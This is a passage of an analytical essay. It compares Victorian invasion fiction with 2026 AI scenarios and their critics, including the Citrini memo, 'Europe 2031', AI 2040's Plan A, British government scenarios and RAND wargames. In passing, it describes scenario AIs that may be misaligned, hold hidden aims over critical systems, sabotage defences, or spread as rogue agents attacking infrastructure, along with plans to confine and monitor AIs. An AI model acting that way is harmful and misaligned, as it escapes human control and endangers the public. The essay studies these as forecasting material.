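Frank Flight answered the memo on 24 February in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), published by Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms on Wall Street. The reply mostly lists factors that would slow the memo's scenario and that the memo leaves out.

Flight first pointed out that unemployment was 4.28 per cent, that advertisements for software engineers were up 11 per cent on the year, and that the share of people using AI at work every day was hardly changing. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) treats these figures as a refutation. But in the memo, advertisements for software jobs don't collapse until November and December 2026, so a count from February could not contradict it.

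He then argued that computing power would limit the damage, because if companies rushed to replace people, the price of computing would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. This is a real constraint, but its strength depends on how much cheaper AI is than people. In the memo, an AI agent does the work of a $180,000 product manager for $200 a month, which makes it 75 times cheaper. On those numbers, computing could become ten times more expensive and she would still lose her job. A stronger criticism would question whether an agent could do her work for $200 a month.

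Flight's third argument is about "Ghost GDP", Citrini Research's term for output that never reaches ordinary people. He argues that output cannot boom while total spending collapses, because someone buys everything an economy produces. He is right about the phrase, but most of the memo's plot is consistent with his argument. In the memo, businesses are buying AI while output grows in 2026, and by mid-2027 output is falling too.

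The memo doesn't fully account for where the savings from AI go. In one example, a company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, which leaves $15 million over. The memo points out that machines buy nothing in shops. But shareholders can spend that money or invest it, and the scenario only works if they do little of either for two years while the government fails to act. Linas similarly objects that every opposing force would have to fail at once, and that the change would have to be ten to twelve times faster than any in history. Harcourt made the same kind of objection to *The Battle of Dorking*.

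Lichtenberg also reports a milder possibility, the "Engels' pause". In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person grew while wages stood still. Robert Allen, the economist who named it, thinks the United States has been in such a pause since the early 1970s. Wages could therefore lag behind output for decades without a crash.

### Testing the memo's account of 2026

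The memo's crash comes in November 2027, but several earlier steps fall in 2026 and can be checked against official statistics. In the story, the first AI layoffs begin early in the year, and in October job openings fall below 5.5 million, 15 per cent fewer than a year before. Flight found little sign of AI disruption in the labour market figures he collected in February, which is some evidence against the early layoffs. The unemployment rate he quoted doesn't count against the memo, because unemployment doesn't rise sharply in the memo's 2026.

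Income figures give the memo some support. Analysts at the Bank of America Institute, whom Lichtenberg quotes, wrote in February that labour income was steadily falling as a share of American output while productivity gains went into profits. But that share has been falling for decades. The memo has it falling by eight percentage points in the fifty years to 2024 and by another ten in the next four, so only a much faster decline would match its scenario.

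Productivity is the most revealing test. In the story, output per hour rises in 2026 at rates "not seen since the 1950s". If companies across the economy were replacing staff with agents and producing as much as before, output per hour would jump. If it rose by only an ordinary amount that year, the first link in the chain would be late or much weaker than the story requires.

### Europe 2031

Eight people wrote *Europe 2031* (2026), including Daan Juijn and Alex Petropoulos of the Arq Foundation, an AI think tank. They describe themselves in it as AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, some of whom had worked on European AI law and on the German and Dutch national AI strategies. They took no money from the AI industry, and they credit AI 2027 with inventing the format. The science writer Tom Chivers turned their draft into a novella, as Scott Alexander had done for AI 2027. Judith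 Dada, another of the eight, recalls in "Europe 2031", a post in her newsletter dadalogue, that the others found her through her posts on X while she was planning her own scenario.

The story came out on 11 June and runs to about 18,000 words. One of its two main characters, an official at the European Commission, cannot persuade her superiors to take AI seriously, while the other gets rich in Silicon Valley. The first part retells real events from January 2025 to June 2026, so readers pass from history to fiction without a break. The invented part, in the summary on the *Europe 2031* website, goes as follows:

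- In 2027 criminals use a powerful free model for a wave of ransomware attacks, which lock victims out of their systems until they pay. Public bodies that had switched to weaker European AI suffer most.
- In 2028 the United States makes the Dutch stop selling older chip-making machines to China. Europe gets nothing in return.
- In 2029 computing power runs short, and the United States rations the best AI by country. Most of Europe lands in the second tier.
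- In 2030 the leading American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and turns their plants into robot factories. The euro comes under pressure.
- In 2031 Washington demands control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the whole AI industry needs.

The scenario calls for tens of gigawatts of data centres on European soil, built with American companies on terms that guarantee Europe access to the best AI. It also recommends an alliance of middle powers such as Britain, Canada and Japan, Danish-style labour laws that make dismissal easy but support the unemployed well, and more investment in industrial robots. Finally, it calls for a hopeful account of what AI could do for Europeans, but acknowledges that it does not provide one.

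### How Brussels took it

According to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, members of the European Parliament read the story, and participants in unofficial talks between Britain and Germany drew on it. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, found that people in Brussels technology circles were widely discussing it. But Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026) notes that the Commission published its plan to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years a week before the story came out. The story therefore cannot have caused the plan, just as Childers did not cause the naval programme he welcomed in his postscript.

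Two days after publication, by Schaefer's count, the US government demanded that Anthropic deny foreigners and anyone outside the country access to its new model Fable. Schaefer presents this as the story's 2029 events happening three years early. The resemblance is partial, since Washington in the story sorts whole countries into tiers because computing power has run short, while the demand in June concerned one company's model. Still, the authors had identified the right weakness, Europe's dependence on American permission.

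Most critics attacked the proposed remedy. Zach Meyers, of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, told Schaefer that spending public money on data centres with American partners would create "a false sense of security", and that Europe should build on its strengths in chip-making machines and specialised models. Juijn replied that few European firms can build at that scale, and that in an emergency Europe could cut the power to American data centres on its own soil. Doing so would also deprive Europe of their computing capacity. Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, objected to copying the American approach at all because of its dangers.

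Others questioned the plot. Giorgos Verdi, of the Open Markets Institute Europe, thought it unfair to show Commission officials as out of touch. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, makes the deeper criticism that the story treats AI as a race with a finish line. If several powers keep strong AI systems and nobody wins outright, a middle power has far more room to bargain and need not face the terrible choice of 2031.

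### Is fiction evidence?

In the Gizmodo article, Mike Pearl, who once published a book of hypothetical disasters, attacks the whole format. He writes that a writer of such a story starts from a terrible ending and works backwards, including only the steps that lead there. Readers take the result for a prediction however clearly the writer denies it. Pearl told his own readers not to base decisions on his book, and some asked him for advice anyway.

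Pearl's account fits Chesney, who chose his ending before he had a plot. It fits AI 2027 less well, because its team wrote forward one period at a time. Pearl is right that a vivid chain of events is no evidence that the events will happen. But a story can also contain claims with their own evidence, which a reader can check, such as Europe's small share of the world's computing power. Confirming those claims should not make the reader more confident in the ransom notes or the phone call about ASML.

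### The likeness to 1871 and 1906

| | *The Battle of Dorking* | *The Invasion of 1910* | Citrini Research's memo | "Europe 2031" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point of view | An old man, fifty years later | A history of the war | A memo from June 2028 | Two characters, with an epilogue in 2034 |
| Time until the main events | A few years at most | Four years | Under two and a half years | Under five years |
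| What readers should do | Demand a better army | Support compulsory training | Check their investments | Demand data centres and alliances |
| Replies | About twenty counter-stories | Parodies | Rival memos | Critical essays |
| Disclaimer | None | None; the preface calls invasion practicable | "A scenario, not a prediction" | "Not meant to be a prediction" |

Imitations of the memo appeared as quickly in 2026 as imitations of *The Battle of Dorking* had in 1871. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (Bloch 2026) copied the memo's form and date but opened with unemployment at 3.1 per cent. Linas moved the crisis to 2035 and made an argument about its speed. Bloch's invented boom is no better evidence about the future than the memo's invented crash, and the same was true of the happier sequels to *Dorking*.

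The disclaimers are new. Le Queux wanted readers to believe that an invasion could happen and said so in his preface, whereas the writers of 2026 wanted the attention a forecast gets without the responsibility. Perhaps they needed disclaimers because they did not believe in their exact dates, but they could also have printed a probability beside the main events, which is harder to leave out of a headline than a disclaimer.

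Readers' power to act has changed more. A reader frightened by Chesney in 1871 could write to a newspaper or wait for an election, while a frightened reader of the memo could sell shares on Monday morning. If Chesney's readers acted, they would make the defeat he described less likely, but selling shares may make the memo's scenario more likely, because in it falling share prices push threatened companies to cut staff and buy AI.

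### Measuring reach and accuracy

A story's reach is separate from its accuracy. Ivan Bloch foresaw the trenches, but hardly anyone remembers him. Le Queux's story about an invasion that Germany was not planning ran in a newspaper that sold more than a million copies a day.

Reach is the easier of the two to measure, but view counts are a poor guide to it. Linas gives 16 million readers on X for the memo, and Ruohang Feng, who adapted Citrini and Shah's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), gives more than twenty million views. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, which is weaker evidence of reading than the sixpence that Blackwood's customers paid. Measuring what readers did would be better. For the memo, one could compare the shares of the companies it names with those of similar companies it leaves out, on that Monday and over the following weeks. For "Europe 2031",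 one could look for its proposals in official documents that did not contain them before June. Similar language is not enough to show influence. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports a warning from an EU envoy that could have come from the story, but officials were worried before the story was published.

Measuring the scenarios' accuracy requires someone to copy out their dated claims now, before anyone knows the answers, and record what other forecasters expect for each. The memo would deserve little credit for predicting growth that economists already expected, and more if the software loans fail in the autumn of 2027 as described. "Europe 2031" is a warning story, so Europe might avoid its ending by taking the advice. The claims to grade are its ransomware wave of 2027 and American rationing of 2029, which depend much less on what Brussels does.

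## AI scenarios used to test plans

Some people write scenarios to find out whether a plan would work, and these scenarios don't need a large audience or correct dates. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which also produced AI 2027, recommends that anyone who proposes a policy try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each company and government is doing what best serves its own interests. The policy has a weak point if the writer cannot reach a good outcome, or can reach one only by having somebody ignore those interests.

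Chesney had an easier job because he described a country ruined for lack of a better army but never had to show the better army winning.

### A pause that nobody could check

The team's best example is from a new scenario it was drafting, in which it wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. Each country would gain by continuing in secret, so each would need to monitor the other's data centres, and much of the technology for that did not exist. The writers added a crash programme to develop it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. They say this changed which policies they thought most urgent. An arms control expert would probably have raised the problem at once, but the team found it by working out how one event would lead to the next.

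The team also tried the method on laws that make AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause. At the crisis point in AI 2027, OpenBrain must either keep using Agent-4, which may be misaligned, or shut it down and let its Chinese rival take the lead. A liability law does not help with that choice. The AI Futures Project concedes that a supporter of such laws may worry about other dangers, such as criminals using AI, and says that people can argue about which future is more likely. The test therefore shows only that liability laws don't help in one scenario, which the team wrote itself.

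Passing the test is weaker evidence about a plan than failing it. The team compares the story to the blueprint a building firm must submit with its bid, which does not entitle the firm to the contract. For most policies, a determined writer can invent a story that ends well, and the team warns that describing a future in detail can make it seem more likely to the writer.

### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 six authors, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, published the scenario they had been drafting. Their announcement, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed author, explains the rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, the American government makes only good choices, while everyone else follows their own interests and tries to thwart the government when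 that benefits them.

In the late 2020s Washington realises that it cannot safely slow AI down alone, because China would carry on. The president proposes a joint system of regulation, and China accepts. It has the same fears about losing control of AI, and it is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. Neither side trusts the other, so they set up three kinds of check:

- The few companies that design and make advanced chips may sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries watch them.
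- Investigators trace the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The authors expect to find 98.5 per cent.
- Both countries move their chips into licensed data centres, where monitoring equipment shows each side what the other is doing.

Alexander says the equipment would take a year or two to develop. According to the summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the first devices would cost a few billion dollars and add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. AI companies would also have to publish their research, though their customers' conversations would stay private.

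In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without the deal. Under the deal, AI reaches the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s and pauses there. Huge numbers of these AIs work on making more powerful systems trustworthy, while confined to guarded data centres and watched by AIs from other companies and countries. Around 2040 people become confident enough to let AIs guard the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

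The scenario uses quantities, as Bloch did, to explain why its delay lasts about ten years. The American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, so the delay is meant to end before the scenario's own deal breaks down. A secret project using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than ten years to become dangerous. Chips and methods also keep improving, so a dangerous AI would eventually need so little equipment that nobody could find it.

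The economic part of the story is much stranger. Every American receives a dividend worth $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, and soon afterwards only 8 per cent have paid work. Mowshowitz, who collects the main criticisms in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), thinks the growth forecast is optimistic but agrees with another commentator that slower growth would hardly change the recommendations. The case for the deal rests on the danger of superintelligence, so a reader can doubt the dividend forecast and still accept the inspections.

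### Objections to Plan A

The plan in *AI 2040* depends most on the American government, the only participant whose usual behavior the scenario sets aside. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that inspections do not settle who stays ahead. China would want access to American methods and time to catch up, which are the things Washington would be most likely to refuse. *AI 2040* explains why China might sign an agreement but assumes that Washington would. A reader of the announcement noted that the scenario also leaves out the possibility that a president alarmed by AI companies would take them over.

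The team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. In a comment on Mowshowitz's survey, one member estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that the deal collapses or badly weakens before a secret project could succeed, or before 2040. Together, these estimates imply a 2.5 to 10 per cent chance that the deal is made and holds. Kokotajlo also told Rodriguez and Cox that the risk of total catastrophe would be about 15 per cent even under Plan A, but that every alternative was worse. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress relies heavily on American work, so slowing American progress would slow China's too.

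Richard Ngo, who had criticised drafts for the team, complained that readers could not tell which events were goals and which were included for realism. Larsen's reply, that a supplement sorts them, is fair, but many readers will never open the supplement. AI 2027 had the same problem.

Other critics doubt that the checks would keep the peace. Under the plan, each side's newest data centres stand where the other can destroy them, so that neither gains by breaking the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before the destruction starts. It adds that radar can show a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree for months about whether a rival's AI was dangerous. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* similarly points out that someone must decide whether a mismatch in the computing records is an accounting error or the first sign of a secret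 project. Kokotajlo's account of the deal partly answers these objections by imagining hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, like the staffs of the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Such contact would help clear up honest mistakes, but it would help less if a government were lying.

A commenter on *AI 2040* objected to its open research because, if everyone can read about new methods, someone may find one that produces superintelligence on ordinary computers, which would make control of the chips useless. Another participant replied that under secrecy the American and Chinese governments would both know the method, and each could run it without telling the other. One author said that restricting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. He was open to stricter rules if governments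 would support them, and thought a complete shutdown, which the scenario includes as "Plan S", might even be better than Plan A. The main argument against a shutdown is that the agreement would probably fail eventually and the race would restart.

### Five futures for British officials

The result of testing a policy against a single story depends on that story. The British Government Office for Science uses several scenarios. Its *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, updates a set that the office developed in 2023 and published in 2025.

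For the first set, more than 70 experts helped to choose five factors that were both important and uncertain. Giving each factor two extreme outcomes produced 32 combinations. The team removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five that were most varied and informative. For the update, the team separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it, which made six factors: how capable AI becomes, who develops it and who can get it, whether it stays secure and under control, how widely people use it, how it affects jobs, and how far countries cooperate. The team then rewrote all the stories.

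| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Jobs | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress has slowed; people still do better on open-ended work | Losses mainly in junior and routine roles | Defences mostly keep up with attackers |
| Open Frontier | Similar, but free models nearly match the best | Considerable losses | Attackers generally ahead |
| Augmented Growth | Can do most of what a remote worker does | Some losses, many new jobs | Allies share safety standards |
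| Transformation Economy | Similar, with people left out of most tasks | Large losses in office work | Systems generally safe |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at almost every mental task | Widespread losses | AIs with hidden aims control critical systems |

The scenarios deliberately include no action by the British government, so that officials can add their own policy to each one and see what changes. A scheme to retrain office workers might be enough in Slow Burn, because most other jobs survive. In Transformation Economy, the workers would have few office jobs to retrain for, and most of the profits that could pay for the scheme go abroad. An official who had read only Slow Burn could easily miss that the scheme depends on other work being available.

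The set gives no probabilities. The Government Office for Science argues that under deep uncertainty more data and calculation cannot settle what will happen. But officials with limited money still have to choose which precautions to buy. If a £1 billion precaution would prevent £10 billion of damage, but only in Take-Off, it is worth buying when the chance of Take-Off is above one in ten. Officials who buy it or turn it down have made a guess about that chance, even if they don't write it down. Two of the five scenarios have slow progress, but that doesn't make slow progress 40% likely, because the writers chose the scenarios for variety and added Augmented Growth partly for balance. The scenarios can also overlap or turn into one another, so it would be easier to ask forecasters about single events, such as whether AI will be able to do most remote work by 2030.

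All the scenarios in a set may also be wrong in the same direction. In Take-Off, the fastest of the five British scenarios, AI overtakes experts at almost everything from 2029. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo estimated in July 2026 that there was an even chance of AI doing all AI research by the end of 2028. If that happens much sooner, officials who have prepared for all five scenarios will be unprepared.

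### Exercises with other players

A lone writer has to invent every participant's response. Experts wrote *The Great War of 189–*, but even they chose Russia's moves themselves. In a tabletop exercise, other people can make those choices. The AI Futures Project thinks its exercises produce more believable stories because each player pursues the aims of one role.

Academics have been developing the game Intelligence Rising since 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that six years of play support the fear that competition will push developers into using unsafe AI, though players assigned to be rivals may race more readily than real companies would. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal-welfare movement met in Warsaw to test their campaigning in a simulated world transformed by AI. *AGI animals wargame* reports that moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply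 repeatedly overrode their efforts, and that mass protest struggled once governments cracked down. This is a good use of the method because the players found a weakness in their plans.

RAND, an American research organisation, has published the most detailed results. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

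In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. In every run the players argued about who had attacked, because the best response to one attacker ruled out the best response to another. Many thought an attack by China would be an act of war and wanted to respond by strengthening American forces near Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They also looked for steps that would be right in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

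The players asked most strongly for a faster way to identify an attacker, partly because RAND had withheld the attacker's identity. Their discovery that the responses conflicted is more useful, because a planner who studied each danger separately might have missed it. The exercise also had no opponent to react to the players' decisions, since they were all on the same side. RAND had written the second turn in advance, so the AI agents spread regardless of what the players had decided.

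In another RAND exercise, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and then an American company says it has already built AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran the exercise six times. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold China back, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with China. The advice a president got would therefore have depended heavily on which players took part. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran ten exercises about an accident with an AI-designed virus, using a larger group of 119 players. The players put better monitoring for outbreaks first among the government's needs.

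### Drafts that readers correct

Asking readers to object to a scenario is easier than gathering players. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, runs the Vignettes Project, in which people write short stories about how advanced AI might arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, writers post drafts for anyone to comment on, then gradually make them more realistic. The group particularly wants comments that point out unrealistic parts. Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" for a workshop on these vignettes.

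Readers who comment on a scenario are good at catching impossible steps, such as a company using more chips than exist. They are less reliable on strange events, because they may object to whatever seems odd. The admirals who read "Danger!" wrongly objected to the sinking of merchant ships for this reason.

### Whether any of this improved a decision

No published study appears to compare decisions made with and without these methods. The clearest effect is on the people who wrote the stories. For example, the AI Futures Project gave the technology for verifying a pause a higher priority, but the only evidence that this improved its plan is the project's own judgment, and no government has tried the plan. The Government Office for Science says that departments have used its scenarios to test policies and keep asking for them, which is evidence of demand but does not show that any policy improved.

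RAND has run by far the most exercises. Rich Girven, a member of its team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios when the first report appeared, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now says it has run hundreds. The reports record what players wanted, which may differ from what would have worked. Smith and colleagues say they need enough runs of each scenario to compare before they can judge which policies are best.

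A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give the same new crisis to officials who had played an exercise and to similar officials who had not, then have judges score the responses without knowing which group they came from. Researchers could also study real events. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, American officials had to respond to an incident somewhat like Robot Insurgency. Those who had played it could say whether it changed their response.

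## Which features of the stories helped foresight and which hurt it

Some writers may have foreseen more than others because of their choices about how far ahead to look, how much to cover and where to stop. The first table gives the circumstances in which nine works appeared.

| Work | Horizon | What the writer wanted | Expert criticism | Commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Battle of Dorking* (1871) | A few years at most | A better army | Officers and politicians, afterwards | Slight |
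| *The Great War of 189–* (1892) | Months | Stronger imperial defence | Experts wrote it | Weekly serial |
| Bloch's study (1898) | No date | No more great wars | A council of Russian experts, at his request | None |
| *The Land Ironclads* (1903) | No date | Engineers in charge | Historians, long afterwards | Magazine story |
| *The Invasion of 1910* (1906) | Four years | Compulsory training | Advisers, beforehand | Heavy |
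| "Danger!" (1914) | A few years | Tunnels and home-grown food | Naval experts, in the same magazine | Magazine story |
| AI 2027 (2025) | Under three years to superintelligence | Nothing at first, a pause since | More than 100 readers beforehand, critics since | Slight |
| Citrini Research's memo (2026) | Under two and a half years | Cautious investors | Citadel Securities, afterwards | An investment newsletter |
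| "Europe 2031" (2026) | Five years | Data centres and alliances | Brussels analysts, afterwards | Slight |

The second table gives their contents, with the largest hit and miss of each. For the AI scenarios it runs to early December 2026.

| Work | Scope | Countermeasures | Length and ending | Checkable numbers | Hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Battle of Dorking* | One invasion | None to the mines | Defeat in three weeks | Few | Brave volunteers without supplies | The landing |
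| *The Great War of 189–* | Whole war | Governments react, armies hardly adapt | Quick campaigns | Few | Balkan attack draws in the powers | Britain on Germany's side |
| Bloch's study | Whole war | Soldiers dig in, and attacks stop | Hunger and revolution after two years or more | Many | Trench deadlock | Russia the safest power |
| *The Land Ironclads* | One machine | Too late | Victory by early afternoon | Some | Armour crosses trenches | One attack wins |
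| *The Invasion of 1910* | One invasion | Civilians rise | Revolt against the occupiers | Many, mostly about events after the landing | Wording of the occupiers' notices | The landing |
| "Danger!" | One weapon | Rerouted ships, no convoys | Surrender in five weeks | Many | Submarines attack food ships | Eight boats are enough |
| AI 2027 | Whole transition | A slowdown in one ending | Two endings | Many | AI speeds up AI research | One company far ahead |
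| Citrini Research's memo | One chain, from jobs to mortgages | Government fails to act | Crisis still growing | Many | Main events not due | Main events not due |
| "Europe 2031" | A continent | Europe acts too late | Washington demands ASML | Some | American limits on access to a model, in part | Main events not due |

### One mechanism or a whole war

"Danger!" proved more accurate than *The Great War of 189–*, but a narrow subject did not guarantee accuracy. *The Riddle of the Sands* is as narrow as "Danger!" and has charts to support it, yet the Germans could not have loaded the invasion barges in secret. The 1882 stories about the French seizing a Channel Tunnel were narrower still, and the tunnel had not been built by 1914. The enemy's plan in "Danger!" was much less demanding than the German plan in *The Riddle of the Sands*, which needed several difficult things to go right at once.

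Bloch's forecast covered a whole war and still did well because readers can judge its parts separately. Someone who rejects his view of Russia can still accept his calculation about infantry crossing open ground. But a reader of *The Invasion of 1910* who rejects the landing has little left except the proclamations. The number of parts in a forecast therefore seems to matter less than how much they depend on one another.

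### The horizon, and who was writing

*The Great War of 189–* did not benefit from its short horizon, because the war came 22 years later than it predicted, and by then Britain had changed sides. Bloch relied on facts that lasted longer, such as the nearly flat flight of a rifle bullet and Germany's need to import wheat, both of which were still true in 1914.

Later forecasts suggest that slow change alone does not make a subject predictable over the long term. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists for the chances of certain slow changes within 5, 10 and 25 years, such as a country declaring that it had nuclear weapons. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) compares these forecasts with what had happened by 2022. The specialists beat the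 generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders, where accuracy also fell faster over time. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time, so this is modest evidence that a long forecast needs someone who understands what drives the change.

War on the Rocks' *Note to Futurists* proposes that no prediction about war is useful beyond 20 years, and that a workable idea must rest on existing or emerging technology. Bloch predicted the trenches 16 years ahead and Wells predicted them 13 years ahead, so both predictions meet both conditions. Wells described atomic bombs 31 years before Hiroshima, which is beyond the 20-year limit, but his idea meets the technology condition because Soddy had already explained how much energy radium held.

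Antulio Echevarria studied forecasts of war on land, at sea, under the sea and in the air, and found that soldiers did better on the near future and amateurs on the distant one. He attributes the soldiers' success to their work on tactical problems, such as how to get men across ground under fire. Journalists and novelists had no such problems to solve, which left them freer to think about the distant future, and some were remarkably accurate. The naval experts who responded to "Danger!" fit this pattern.

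The line between amateurs and professionals is not always clear. The publisher of Echevarria's book lists Bloch with Wells among the notable speculators, while a review notice quoted by the bookseller Fishpond calls him a professional military thinker. Bloch made the best long-range forecast of the land war, so whichever group includes him has a better record. There were also many amateurs, and people remember the few who were right, which makes amateurs as a group look more accurate than they were.

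Officers can also misjudge the near future. In *Tomorrow's Army*, Echevarria (1998) observed that American planners faced the same central problem as planners a century before, which was how to cross the deadly zone quickly. In *Anticipating Contemporary War*, Echevarria (2011) judged that the American planners' ideas had served badly in Iraq and Afghanistan. The planners had held many workshops and war games but done little rigorous analysis, and they had expected speed, precision and information to replace large numbers of troops. He quotes the historian Michael Howard, who said in 1974 that peacetime doctrine is always wrong and that what matters is the "capacity to get it right quickly when the moment arrives".

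### The last war and the decisive battle

Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, examines about 150 years of such forecasts in *The Future of War* (2017) and finds that most were wrong. He thinks the most common mistake is to expect one battle to decide the war. According to Schake, in *Book Review Roundtable*, Freedman traces this idea to strategists who studied Napoleon's victory at Jena and defeat at Waterloo but neglected his long campaigns in Spain and Russia. In 1870 the Prussians captured the French emperor and his army at Sedan, which seemed to confirm the idea. But France fought on for almost five months, and the battle proved less decisive than it first appeared, as The American Interest's *The Future of War* (2017) notes. In the story Chesney wrote in spring 1871, Britain collapses as France had at Sedan but does not fight on afterwards.

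A related hope is that a surprise attack will settle a war at the start. Neiberg's *Predicting War* (2018) cites Germany's attack in the west in 1914, its invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. All three began well, but none won the war. Civilians endured far more than the planners expected, allies joined in, and industrial countries replaced their losses. Freedman concludes that once an enemy survives the first blow, factors outside the fighting become steadily more important. Colomb and his colleagues ended their western campaign with a great French victory, so they never had to describe the hunger and debt that come later in a war. Bloch assumed that no battle would be decisive, so he studied the hunger and debt.

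Copying the last war sometimes worked. The proclamations Le Queux borrowed from it proved accurate because in 1914 the same army was again trying to control civilians behind its lines. Copying worked badly for the fighting, because rifles and field guns had changed.

New weapons, like old victories, encourage people to expect quick, easy wars. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Future of War* quotes Freedman's remark that new technology has often "encouraged a fantasy of a war that was fast, easy, and decisive". Wells's land ironclads, for example, win a war in less than a day.

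Freedman also blames advocacy, officials who have reasons not to think about the unthinkable, and organisations that extrapolate from the recent past. Mike Gallagher, then a congressman on the House Armed Services Committee, complains in the same roundtable that these reasons appear only near the end of the book and give policymakers little help. Freedman adds that some forecasters make the opposite mistake of announcing that everything is about to change. He is probably right about both, but a writer cannot tell from his account which mistake they are making.

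Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh, who were working on defence technology when they wrote for the roundtable, think Freedman gives up too easily. They argue that economic strength and better technology explain the outcome of most wars between great powers, and cite the First World War, in which American industry tipped the balance. Economic strength does help explain who won, but it was less useful for predicting what would happen to each country, as Bloch's forecast for Russia shows.

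### Countermeasures

The stories were weakest when one side had a new weapon and the other side either did nothing about it, as in *The Battle of Dorking*, or had no time to adapt, as in *The Land Ironclads* and "Danger!".

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes the same complaint about AI 2027 in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. Even in the scenario's bad ending, medicine can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, and a society with such medicine should be much harder to kill with a biological weapon. Buterin accepts that many of the defences he has in mind would be unrealistic to deploy quickly today, but the world of AI 2027 has more advanced technology.

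In the race ending, the AI advises the government and directs the factories, so it could neglect or sabotage the defences. That answers Buterin's objection only for defences the AI controls. A writer would still have to explain how the AI overcame a hospital or foreign government with its own equipment.

### Policy, money and critics

A policy demand hurt a story's foresight most when only one kind of event could justify it. Roberts campaigned to train every young man for home defence, which makes sense if a foreign army is going to land. Le Queux therefore wrote a landing by Germany, the country that had the ships. A story in which the Germans only wore down the British fleet, as they actually planned to do, would not have supported the campaign. Conan Doyle wanted Britain to grow more food at home, which is useful whichever country cuts off its shipping, so he could give the submarines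 to an imaginary country without weakening his case.

Neiberg reports that Freedman prefers popular fiction to specialist writing in one respect, because specialists usually argue for more attention to their own subject and entertainers don't need to. This reasoning fits the films Freedman discusses, such as *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war by hacking into a military computer. But Chesney and Le Queux wrote fiction to argue for a cause, so it does not apply to them.

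Writing stories to sell also had drawbacks. These are easier to see in Conan Doyle and Wells, who each treated one subject in an essay and then in a story. Both stories were bolder than the essays, which made Conan Doyle's forecast about submarines worse and Wells's forecast about armoured machines better. Two pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that writing a story can lead an author to pursue an idea he would otherwise have dropped, and then to go beyond the evidence to reach an ending.

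Expert criticism helped readers most when they could see it. Le Queux based his campaign on the one plan his advisers finally settled on, whereas readers of the Strand in 1914 could read the criticism alongside the story and learn that eight submarines were too few.

### What detail does to belief

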